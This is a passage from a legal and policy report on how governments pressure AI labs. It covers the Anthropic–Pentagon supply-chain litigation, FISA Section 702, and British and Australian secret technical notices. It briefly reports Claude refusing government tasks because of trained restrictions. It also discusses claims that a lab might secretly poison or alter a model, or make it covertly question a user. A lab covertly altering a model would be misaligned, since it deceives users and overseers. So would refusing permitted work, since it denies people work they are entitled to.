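Lin suspended the posted orders and the § 3252 designation on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on August 27. The central question was the government's motive. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for what it says on a matter of public concern, and Lin found that Anthropic's criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment.

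Much of Lin's evidence came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. But no one at the Pentagon had called the two limits a risk in the two years they had been in place. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this, partly because Michael was still negotiating the contract privately while his superiors publicly denounced the company.

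She also found that the security rationale had changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. After the company replied that it could do neither, the government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. But the Pentagon decides when to deploy each new model and tests it first. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left distrust of the company as the only reason to single it out.

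The § 3252 designation failed on other grounds too. Lin read the statute as covering covert sabotage, which a company does not commit by openly insisting on contract terms. The department had not explained to Congress what milder measures it had considered. Its own regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was running the negotiations, wrote it instead. Anthropic also had no chance to respond before the punishment began, which violated its right to due process.

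Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin's ruling also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and to buy from another lab.

### The Washington ruling

In Washington, by contrast, the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

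On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. He gave three reasons. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. And a recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

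Lin had looked at similar incidents and found them much less serious. In the refusals she described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation while talking to a software vendor. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

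Katsas's worry about trained restrictions is reasonable, since nobody can fully predict when a model will refuse, but it applies to every lab that trains its models to refuse anything. Anthropic differed from other labs in its position on the contract, and the majority relied on that openly when it rejected the First Amendment claim. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found no due process violation, because the department had given prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

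The majority had to read § 4713 broadly to treat a contract position as a supply-chain risk. It took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, so neither word required bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic, objects that this reading turns a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers.

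Judge Karen Henderson made much the same objection in her dissent, arguing that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. Her objection matters to every lab with a usage policy, because these policies consist of such restrictions.

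The two courts' readings of the statutes can be partly reconciled, because Lin was interpreting "adversary" and "subvert", which suggest hostility much more strongly than "any person" and "manipulate". Their accounts of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile, because both courts were examining decisions the same official made in the same week.

On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when the congressional record shows what threats the law was meant to address.

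On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request for a full-court rehearing, which was still pending. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. That is encouraging for Anthropic, but three cases are a small sample and full-court rehearings are rare. The § 4713 exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

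### Who should set the limits

The government's practical argument is that a commander cannot depend on a tool whose maker keeps a say in how the military uses it. Michael's best example came from a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have to wait for the company's permission.

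The government's other argument is about democracy. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026) makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court. Anthropic's supporters there included retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

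Anthropic did not dispute that the military makes military decisions. It based its limit on weapons on its judgment that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. A manufacturer knows this kind of thing about its product, but the Pentagon runs its own tests and could reasonably say that it can judge Claude's reliability for itself.

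The argument over surveillance concerns gaps in the law as well as Claude's reliability. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, "any lawful use" permits things that Congress never considered. The government can answer that Congress, not a supplier, should fill that gap. Anthropic can answer that it should not have to take part until Congress does. Buying from another supplier would be consistent with both positions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The argument that Congress should set the limits is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms, but it does not justify telling private companies to shun Anthropic.

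### What other labs accepted

The Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work the day after Hegseth's post. It claimed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. A critical commentary in Lawfare found the contract language that OpenAI published much weaker than these claims. xAI, the maker of Grok, agreed to have no restrictions.

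| Lab | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Contract prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Contract prohibits mass surveillance |
| OpenAI | Contract restricts them only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Original contract prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of private information |
| xAI | No restriction | No restriction |
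| Google | Terms not published | Terms not published |

OpenAI's weapons clause adds little to an any-lawful-use clause. It depends partly on a department directive that Hegseth can rewrite, so the Pentagon could relax the restriction without asking OpenAI. OpenAI's original surveillance clause did not rule out monitoring that had some constraints. In early March, OpenAI responded to criticism by adding a promise that the department would not intentionally use the company's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. This brings its terms closer to Anthropic's, although the word "intentionally" excludes incidental surveillance.

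OpenAI also said that it would keep technical safeguards around its models, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. In principle, these safeguards could be more effective than Anthropic's limits, because a classifier can block a request, while a contract clause depends on someone noticing a breach. But a lab that has agreed to all lawful uses is badly placed to block a lawful request. The September ruling adds to the difficulty, because if restrictions that stop a model from doing government work are evidence of a supply-chain risk, a working classifier is stronger evidence than a contract clause the lab can't enforce.

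Google supplied the first model on GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025. Earlier that year, Google had dropped the pledge in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, so it had no published rule of the kind Anthropic was defending.

The demand has also spread beyond the military. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for civilian agencies, proposed a clause requiring AI vendors to license their systems for any lawful government purpose. The draft would also have barred a system from refusing work because of its vendor's discretionary policies. To comply, a vendor might have to retrain its model as well as change its written usage policy.

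### The cost of refusing

Anthropic's documented losses are much smaller than the headline figures. Defense News reported the company's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, but in the evidence before Lin, the billions were a forecast of what would happen if the full ban took effect. Anthropic estimated that it would then lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

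The losses up to then were more modest. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they worried about being associated with it. Government lawyers pointed out that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, its valuation had risen, and agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts. Lin thought this showed little about what the full ban would have done, because her March injunction had suspended most of it after four weeks.

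The September ruling may also cost Anthropic business that the law still permits. The § 4713 exclusion covers only work for the Pentagon, but a contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that no employee used it on a military project. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise military contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

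Refusing to buy from a lab works better as a substitute for ordering it to produce the more the lab needs the business and the more willing its rivals are to accept the government's terms. Anthropic had enough other customers to refuse, which would have been much harder for a lab that earned most of its money from the military. No court in either case suggested that the Pentagon must keep buying from a company whose terms it dislikes.

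## Can intelligence services make a lab cooperate in secret?

Intelligence services in several countries can make a company hand over its customers' messages and keep quiet about it. The main American power of this kind, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), lapsed in June 2026 but still binds companies that had already received orders under it. Chinese law imposes a duty to assist intelligence work, but its wording is so broad that lawyers disagree about what it requires. These powers clearly cover data a lab holds, but it is much less certain that they let a government change how a model behaves.

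### How Section 702 works

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after Senate investigators found that the executive branch had spied on Americans because of their political views. Under the original act, the government must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 702, added in 2008, removed that step for foreigners outside the United States. The court approves the program's rules for up to a year at a time but does not approve individual targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. According to Michigan Public (2026), the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year.

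Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification, with procedures for choosing targets and for limiting what agencies keep about Americans. They must attest that gathering foreign intelligence is a significant purpose of the collection, but they need not identify the places or facilities where it will happen. The court normally has 30 days to decide.

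Once the court approves, the two officials can send a written directive to any "electronic communication service provider". The company must immediately provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition", in a way that keeps the collection secret. The government pays the company at the going rate, and nobody can sue the company for helping.

Agencies may not use Section 702 to target Americans anywhere, or anyone known to be in the United States. Even if a lab promises every user the same privacy, the law protects a user in Ohio from being targeted this way but not a Brazilian in Brazil.

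### Whether it covers AI chat services

No public court ruling has decided whether an AI lab is an "electronic communication service provider", but the definition probably covers a lab that runs a chat service. It includes telephone companies, services that let users send or receive electronic communications, and services that offer computer storage or processing to the public.

Section 702 borrows these two categories from the laws that govern police access to messages. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that AI companies fit at least one of them, and that both a user's prompts and a model's answers count as the contents of communications. She cites a federal warrant served on OpenAI under the statute that contains those categories, but admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an email case. Her argument is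 about criminal investigations, but if she is right, the same reasoning would bring a chat service under Section 702.

A lab could still contest a directive for a particular product. emptywheel's *FISC Rules That Redacted Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023) quotes a ruling by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals, that the definition depends on "the service being rendered". The company in that case accepted directives for one kind of service and successfully challenged a directive for another. The courts redacted its name, but EFF, a digital rights group, cites a New York Times report that it was a data center.

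Congress responded in 2024 by widening the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that "may be used to transmit or store" communications, according to the U.S. Code. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. In the Congressional Record (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee called the change a "technical modification" to fill a gap that the litigation had opened. EFF says the new definition could cover landlords and maintenance workers.

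The committee's leaders later tried to narrow the new category to the type of service in the court case. *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified*, by the advocacy group Restore the Fourth, reproduces the proposed text and objects that the type of service is secret. Despite the title, Congress never added the limit to the code, and a current bill proposes it again. The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use the new category only for that type of provider, but a later attorney general could abandon that promise.

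Under the wider definition, a lab would find it hard to argue that talking to a chatbot isn't communication, since the lab has access to servers that store the conversation. The definition also covers the cloud companies that own many of those servers. If an agency sent its directive to a cloud company, the lab might never learn that anyone had copied its users' conversations.

A lab whose customers download the weights and run the model themselves never receives their conversations, so it has no conversations to hand over. If a lab stores conversations for safety monitoring, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, it could be ordered to hand them over for as long as it keeps them.

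### Refusing a directive

A company that objects can ask the surveillance court to modify the directive or set it aside, but the directive stays in force while the court decides. The court assigns a judge within 24 hours, and the judge has five days to reject the petition if it is frivolous. Otherwise the petition gets a full review, normally within 30 days. The judge can rule for the company only if the directive fails the statute's requirements or is otherwise unlawful, so a conflict with the lab's usage policy is no defense.

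If the company simply refuses, the attorney general can ask the court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Either side can appeal to the Court of Review and then to the Supreme Court. Petitions are sealed, and the government can ask the judge to read its classified arguments without showing them to the company.

The statute sets no amount for fines, but the government threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day or more in 2008, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). Yahoo had refused directives under the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702. It lost in the surveillance court, began to comply, and lost again on appeal. The appeal ruling was published in redacted form in early 2009, but Yahoo could not reveal its involvement until 2013.

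The Yahoo and data center cases show that companies can get a real hearing. Only the data center won, and its victory was brief because Congress rewrote the definition soon afterwards.

### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress passed two short extensions, then let it lapse on June 12. Members disagreed mainly over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans.

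Companies must still comply because Congress planned for a lapse. A transition clause keeps every existing "order, authorization, or directive" in force until it expires, and the surveillance court approved new certifications on March 17, 2026. Collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) adds that companies are still immune from lawsuits, can still challenge directives and can still be held in contempt.

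The surveillance court settled a similar question in Yahoo's case. The Protect America Act expired in February 2008, while the government's motion against Yahoo was pending, but the court held that the directives still bound Yahoo and that it could enforce them. The Court of Review upheld the order without discussing that point. The Brennan Center, which favors reform of Section 702, notes that Congress has since strengthened the transition clause.

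A lab that had received no directive by June 12 faces more uncertainty. The clause preserves directives "issued" before the repeal, which suggests that officials cannot send new ones. But it also preserves the authorizations under which officials issue directives, and the government could argue that this lets it add companies until March.

Congress had not renewed the law by November 20, when *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on a push to renew it before newly elected members take their seats. No report of a renewal had appeared by December 5. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes one plan, which is to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act now because he expects the next Congress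 to insist on a very different law. Senator Ron Wyden opposes any renewal without major reforms.

If Congress does nothing, after March 17 the government will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two Republican committee chairs have urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The president can use an executive order to direct what agencies collect, but probably could not use one to force an unwilling company to help unless a statute authorized it.

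### China's duty to assist

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep any secrets they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organizations and citizens for necessary support, assistance and cooperation. The verb in Article 14, *yaoqiu*, can mean "request" or "demand", and translations differ.

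Article 16 allows intelligence officers who have obtained approval and shown identification to enter restricted places, question people and organizations, and consult or take relevant files, materials and objects.

Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 also requires organizations and individuals to cooperate when police and state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crime. The agencies must go through "strict approval procedures". A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), and its responsible managers face smaller fines. Article 36 restricts handing data to foreign authorities.

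On the narrow reading, "in accordance with law" means that a company must help only in ways a specific law provides for. Article 8 of the National Intelligence Law supports this reading by requiring intelligence work to follow the law and protect the rights of individuals and organizations. The penalties are also consistent with it, because the law punishes obstructing intelligence work but has no separate penalty for declining to assist. In 2018 the telecom company Huawei sent American regulators an opinion by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, who concluded that Chinese law did not let the state order equipment makers to plant backdoors in their products.

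Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, criticized the Zhong Lun opinion in 2019, mainly because limits in the law's text matter little if a company has nowhere to enforce them. Chinese courts are under the Communist Party's leadership, and the National Intelligence Law gives a company only the right to complain to a higher authority or a supervisory body. The approvals in Articles 16 and 35 also come from within the state, under rules that the articles do not spell out. On this broader reading, a company must do whatever the agency asks.

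Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who runs the website China Law Translate, thinks foreign commentators overstate the importance of Article 7. In his view, the article is general, and the authorities' power over companies never depended on it.

The narrow reading of Article 7 fits the wording better, but it gives a lab little protection for its data. Article 16 lets officers take files and Article 35 requires cooperation with demands for data, so an agency seeking a lab's user records would not need a broad reading of Article 7. The two readings differ much more on whether an agency could order a company to redesign a product, which neither Article 16 nor Article 35 mentions.

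### What is known about China's use of these powers

No company has published an order it received under the National Intelligence Law. Huawei and TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, have both denied receiving demands to spy for the state. Because the law requires secrecy, these denials are weak evidence that they received none, but the lack of published orders is not evidence that companies have complied in secret.

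In the best-documented case, the Beijing State Security Bureau sent Yahoo's Beijing office a written demand in April 2004 for information about an email account belonging to Shi Tao. Shi was a journalist who had sent a foreign website the government's instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Yahoo handed over the records, and in 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison. The case supports Daum's point because it shows that state security could get user data from a foreign company's local office long before Article 7 existed.

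American claims about more recent companies rest mostly on inference. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The Court accepted as a reasonable inference that China might use ByteDance to obtain Americans' data, without requiring proof that it had. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services and sharing user information with the state. The official published no evidence and identified no order under China's intelligence law. If DeepSeek did help willingly, its help would not show what the law can compel.

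### Britain and India

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister send a national security notice to a telecommunications operator in the country if a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, approves it first. The operator must take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security, and may not reveal that the notice exists without permission. The minister cannot use a notice mainly to obtain something for which the act requires a warrant, such as the content of messages.

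The act defines telecommunications broadly enough that a company offering an online chat service in Britain could well count as an operator. The permitted steps include providing services that help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively", and a minister might argue that this covers giving the agency access to a model. The act also provides for technical capability notices, which concern building access into a product.

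Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act of 2000 lets senior home affairs officials order the interception, monitoring or decryption of information on any computer. The grounds range from national defense to the investigation of any offense. The company must provide technical assistance and keep the order confidential. Anyone who fails to assist can go to prison for up to seven years. A committee of officials reviews the orders afterwards, and no judge has to approve them.

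### Help that would change the model

When a lab hands over a conversation, the user loses privacy, but the lab's usage policy doesn't change, and the model still answers and refuses the same requests. Most of the intelligence powers described here were written for this kind of help, and a lab can give it while truthfully saying that its usage policy is the same everywhere.

An agency may sometimes need more than copies of conversations. Suppose Larch, the invented lab, notices a user abroad asking its model how to make a nerve agent. Larch's policy calls for closing the account, but an intelligence agency that is reading the conversations wants the user to keep talking. The agency could ask Larch to leave the account open. The model would still refuse to help with the weapon, but Larch would have stopped enforcing its policy against one person for a reason it could not disclose.

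It is unclear whether Section 702 would require Larch to comply with such a request. The government could argue that complying is assistance "necessary to accomplish the acquisition". Larch could reply that the statute requires it to hand over communications it already carries, but does not require it to keep a customer.

The government's case would be even weaker if it wanted Larch to retrain the model or secretly instruct it to question a particular user for information. That would create communications as well as collect them. The statute also requires help that produces "a minimum of interference" with the service the target receives, and having the chatbot interrogate the target would make it a different service. No public ruling has tested either request, though a secret ruling may exist.

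In China, an agency that wanted a model changed would have to rely on the general words "support, assist and cooperate". It may rarely need to, because Chinese regulators already control public chatbots' answers through published rules. The British notice may be the easiest of these powers to stretch because the word "steps" is so broad, though a judicial commissioner would have to agree that the steps were proportionate.

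### Why outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can check whether a lab treats all countries alike by reading its policy and testing its models from different places, but neither method reveals a disclosure order. If Larch copied every message from one user in Jakarta to an American agency, testers in Jakarta, Paris and Chicago would still get identical answers.

Tests are better at finding changes in behavior, but only if the change affects many people. Researchers in a country could notice within days if Larch weakened a refusal for all users there. But if Larch changed the model's instructions for only 12 accounts, nobody else would see a difference, and those 12 users would have little to compare their answers with.

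American law lets companies publish how many national security orders they receive, but only in broad ranges. A company that reports receiving between 0 and 499 orders may have received none. When a product receives its first order, most of the permitted formats also require the company to leave that order out of the count for 540 days. By then an AI lab may have replaced the model several times. China has no comparable reporting system.

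Even the legal basis for the current American collection is secret. On April 30, 2026, Wyden read into the record a letter from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asking for the March court ruling to be published within 15 days. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the administration is breaking the law by withholding the ruling. In November the privacy group EPIC sued for the ruling, which it says describes "major compliance problems".

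Most of a lab's own staff would not know of a secret order, so they could sincerely tell the public that the same rules apply everywhere. A lab with no secret orders cannot easily prove that it has none, since a lab under a secret order could publish the same policy and test results.

### The powers compared

How far each law reaches abroad depends on its wording and on the state's leverage over the company. China, for example, could apply its National Intelligence Law to an American lab through any office the lab opened in China.

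| | US: Section 702 | China: National Intelligence Law | China: Data Security Law, Article 35 | UK: national security notice | India: Section 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order | Attorney general and director of national intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Police and state security agencies | A secretary of state | Senior home affairs officials |
| What | Communications of foreigners abroad, and help in collecting them | "Support, assistance and cooperation"; access to files and places | Data | Steps necessary for national security | Interception, monitoring, decryption and technical help |
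| Review | Court approves yearly rules; company can challenge a directive | Internal approval for access to files and places; complaint to a higher authority | Internal approval | Judicial commissioner approves beforehand | Committee of officials reviews afterwards |
| Secrecy | Company must protect the secrecy of the collection | Company must keep intelligence secrets | None in the article; secrecy laws may apply | No disclosure without permission | Company must keep the order confidential |
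| Penalty | Contempt; $250,000 a day threatened in 2008 | For obstruction, up to 15 days' detention or prosecution | Up to 500,000 yuan for the company | Court order to comply | Up to seven years in prison |
| Reach abroad | Targets abroad; company must be within reach of US courts | Agencies may work abroad; duty covers "all organizations and citizens" | No express reach; depends on a presence in China | Operators in the UK | Offenses abroad that involve a computer in India |

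## Can a government order a lab to change its product so that police can get in?

Britain and Australia both let the government order a company to build, or keep, the technical ability to give investigators its users' data. The orders are secret, and both laws apply to foreign companies with local users. No court has decided how either law applies to an AI lab, but the wording probably covers handing over stored chats and monitoring a suspect's chats live. It may also cover secretly altering one user's assistant. Apple received such an order in Britain and withdrew a security feature there while keeping it everywhere else, which is the best evidence of what these orders do in practice.

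### How the British notices work

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which makes sure that the company can carry out a warrant when it arrives. Investigators still need a warrant or another authorization to read messages. The Home Office explains in its *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) that a company under such a notice may continue to encrypt data, as long as it can still remove the encryption on demand.

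*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* list everything a notice can require. A company may have to start handing over a suspect's messages within one working day, as close to real time as is practicable. It may have to remove encryption that it applied itself, where practicable. It may also need the capacity to intercept the messages of up to one in 10,000 of its British users at once. If Larch, the invented lab, had 20 million users in Britain, that would be 2,000 people.

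Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the company and consider the benefits, cost, number of users and technical feasibility. A judicial commissioner must then approve the decision. The commissioner reviews the minister's reasons for thinking the notice necessary and proportionate, which is less demanding than deciding the matter from scratch. A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it with a commissioner's approval.

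A company can ask for a review, which may take 180 days. It does not have to build anything during that time, but the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* bars it from making changes that would reduce its ability to help. If Larch were about to encrypt its users' chats, it would have to postpone the launch during the review.

The act makes these notices as secret as national security notices, so the company and its staff need the minister's permission to mention one. A notice may also require the company to tell the government about new services and planned changes to existing ones.

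Since 2024 the government has also been able to require companies that have no technical capability notice to warn it before making certain changes to their services. Part 9 of the act lets it give a "notification notice" to any operator that has ever assisted with a warrant or other authorization under the act, and no judge has to approve the notice. The government cannot veto the change, but it gains time to prepare an order. Changes to how long a company keeps data can count, so a lab that wanted to start deleting chats sooner might have to tell the Home Office first.

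A notice can require a company outside Britain to act outside Britain. The 2024 amendments extended the law to companies that control a system abroad which another firm uses to serve people in Britain. A Californian lab might therefore fall under the act because a British company had built the lab's model into an app. techUK, a British technology trade association, objected that this would make one company liable for the actions of another. The minister can ask a British court to enforce a notice against a foreign company if the notice concerns intercepting messages or handing over records of who contacted whom, but not if it concerns hacking into devices.

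### The order to Apple

Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and photos, so it can open them when it receives a valid warrant. In late 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys on the user's devices. Apple cannot read data protected this way, even with a warrant.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to keep access to such data. Privacy International, a campaign group that is suing the government over the reported order, says in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that it covered users worldwide. Later that month Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. Apple told customers that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would, but it could not mention any notice.

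The American government took Apple's side. President Trump compared the order to something you hear about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a way into Americans' data. But in October the Financial Times reported that ministers had issued a second order in September, covering only "British users". Privacy International points out that the public doesn't know whether that means citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

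Apple had meanwhile brought a claim to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The government asked to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. It later dismissed the claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

On November 19, 2026, the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice, rejecting the government's argument that doing so would harm national security. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), they inferred that the government had authorized the newspaper briefings about the notice, so confirming it would tell adversaries little. The contents of the notice are still secret.

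The judgment also describes how the gag, controlled by a British minister, limited what Apple could tell American lawmakers. Two members of Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in more detail with Congress.

The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. Apple questions whether the act lets ministers regulate the security a company offers its customers, and whether the notice intrudes on privacy more than its purpose requires. The parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. The tribunal may never rule on these questions, because the government could still withdraw the notice or settle.

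### Why Apple changed the product only in Britain

The gag prevents Apple from explaining its choice, but the alternatives look worse for the company. Building a way into Advanced Data Protection would have broken Apple's promise never to create a backdoor. It would also have weakened the feature for all customers if they used the same software. Withdrawing the feature worldwide would have let Apple keep one set of rules, but customers in countries that had demanded nothing would have lost the feature too.

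Withdrawing it in one country was also easy because Apple already had a product that met the government's wishes. Ordinary iCloud accounts use the weaker protection by default, so British customers only lost the option to switch to the stronger one. An AI lab could likewise withdraw an optional privacy setting in one country, but not behavior trained into a single model that serves every country.

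Martin concludes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. That is plausible for the second notice, which reportedly concerned only British users. The withdrawal could not have fully satisfied a worldwide order, since everyone outside Britain kept the feature. It is also incomplete within Britain, because Apple cannot remotely turn the feature off for people who already use it, and by November 21, 2026 it had still not set a deadline for them to do so themselves.

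### Australia's ban on "systemic weakness"

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 gives the authorities three ways to seek a company's help.

| | Technical assistance request | Technical assistance notice | Technical capability notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company comply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it covers | Voluntary help | Help the company can already give | A new capability that the company must build |
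| Who issues it | Head of a police or intelligence agency | Head of a police agency or of the domestic security service | Attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval |

The maximum fine for a company that disobeyed was about A$10 million when the act passed, and it has risen since. Anyone who reveals a notice without authority can go to prison for up to five years. Investigators still need a warrant wherever they would otherwise need one, but no judge has to approve the notice itself. A company that objects to a technical capability notice can have a retired judge and a technical expert assess it, and the attorney-general must consider their report.

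Unlike the British law, the act bars any request or notice that would make a company build a systemic weakness into a form of electronic protection or stop the company from fixing one. It defines such a weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology", and excludes a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The act also bars making a company build a new ability to decrypt, or do anything that would make encryption less effective for people who are not targets.

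An Australian order to hold keys for every user of Advanced Data Protection would therefore probably be unlawful. The limit is less clear for smaller changes, because the act does not define "class of technology", which could mean all smartphones or one model of phone. No court has settled this, partly because the strongest power, the technical capability notice, has been used so little. The government's annual reports up to mid-2023 record no such notices and show that police relied almost entirely on voluntary requests.

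### India, Canada and the European Union

India's Section 69, which lets officials order a company to decrypt information, is in force but gives them less power to make a company redesign its product. Rules from 2009 limit decryption orders to information that the company encrypted itself or whose key it controls. A separate rule from 2021 requires large messaging services to be able to trace the first sender of a message. WhatsApp challenged that rule in court, and in 2024 it told judges in Delhi that it would leave India if it had to break its encryption.

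Canada's government proposed a comparable system in June 2025 as part of a border security bill, C-2. The bill would let the public safety minister secretly order electronic service providers to build ways for authorities to access information. It defines an electronic service to include the creation, storage and processing of information, which closely fits a chatbot. Providers would not have to introduce a "systemic vulnerability", but the cabinet could define that term by regulation. In October 2025 the government moved other parts of the bill into separate legislation but left the access powers in C-2.

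The EU has no general law like the British one. In a June 2025 roadmap on police access to data, the European Commission promised to study technical options for encrypted data in 2026 and to provide Europol, the EU's police agency, with better decryption tools from 2030. A separate proposal on child abuse material would originally have let authorities order services to scan private messages, but in November 2025 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning.

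### Could these laws reach an AI assistant?

A lab that runs a chat service in Britain is probably a telecommunications operator for these notices too. The act's definitions include signals passing "between a person and a thing", and any service that helps create, manage or store communications sent over a network. The Home Office calls these definitions intentionally broad and applies them to webmail and cloud storage. Because they include storage, a lab could not easily argue that it only takes part in conversations rather than carrying them. Australia's act covers anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in the country, so a lab would have almost no argument that it is exempt.

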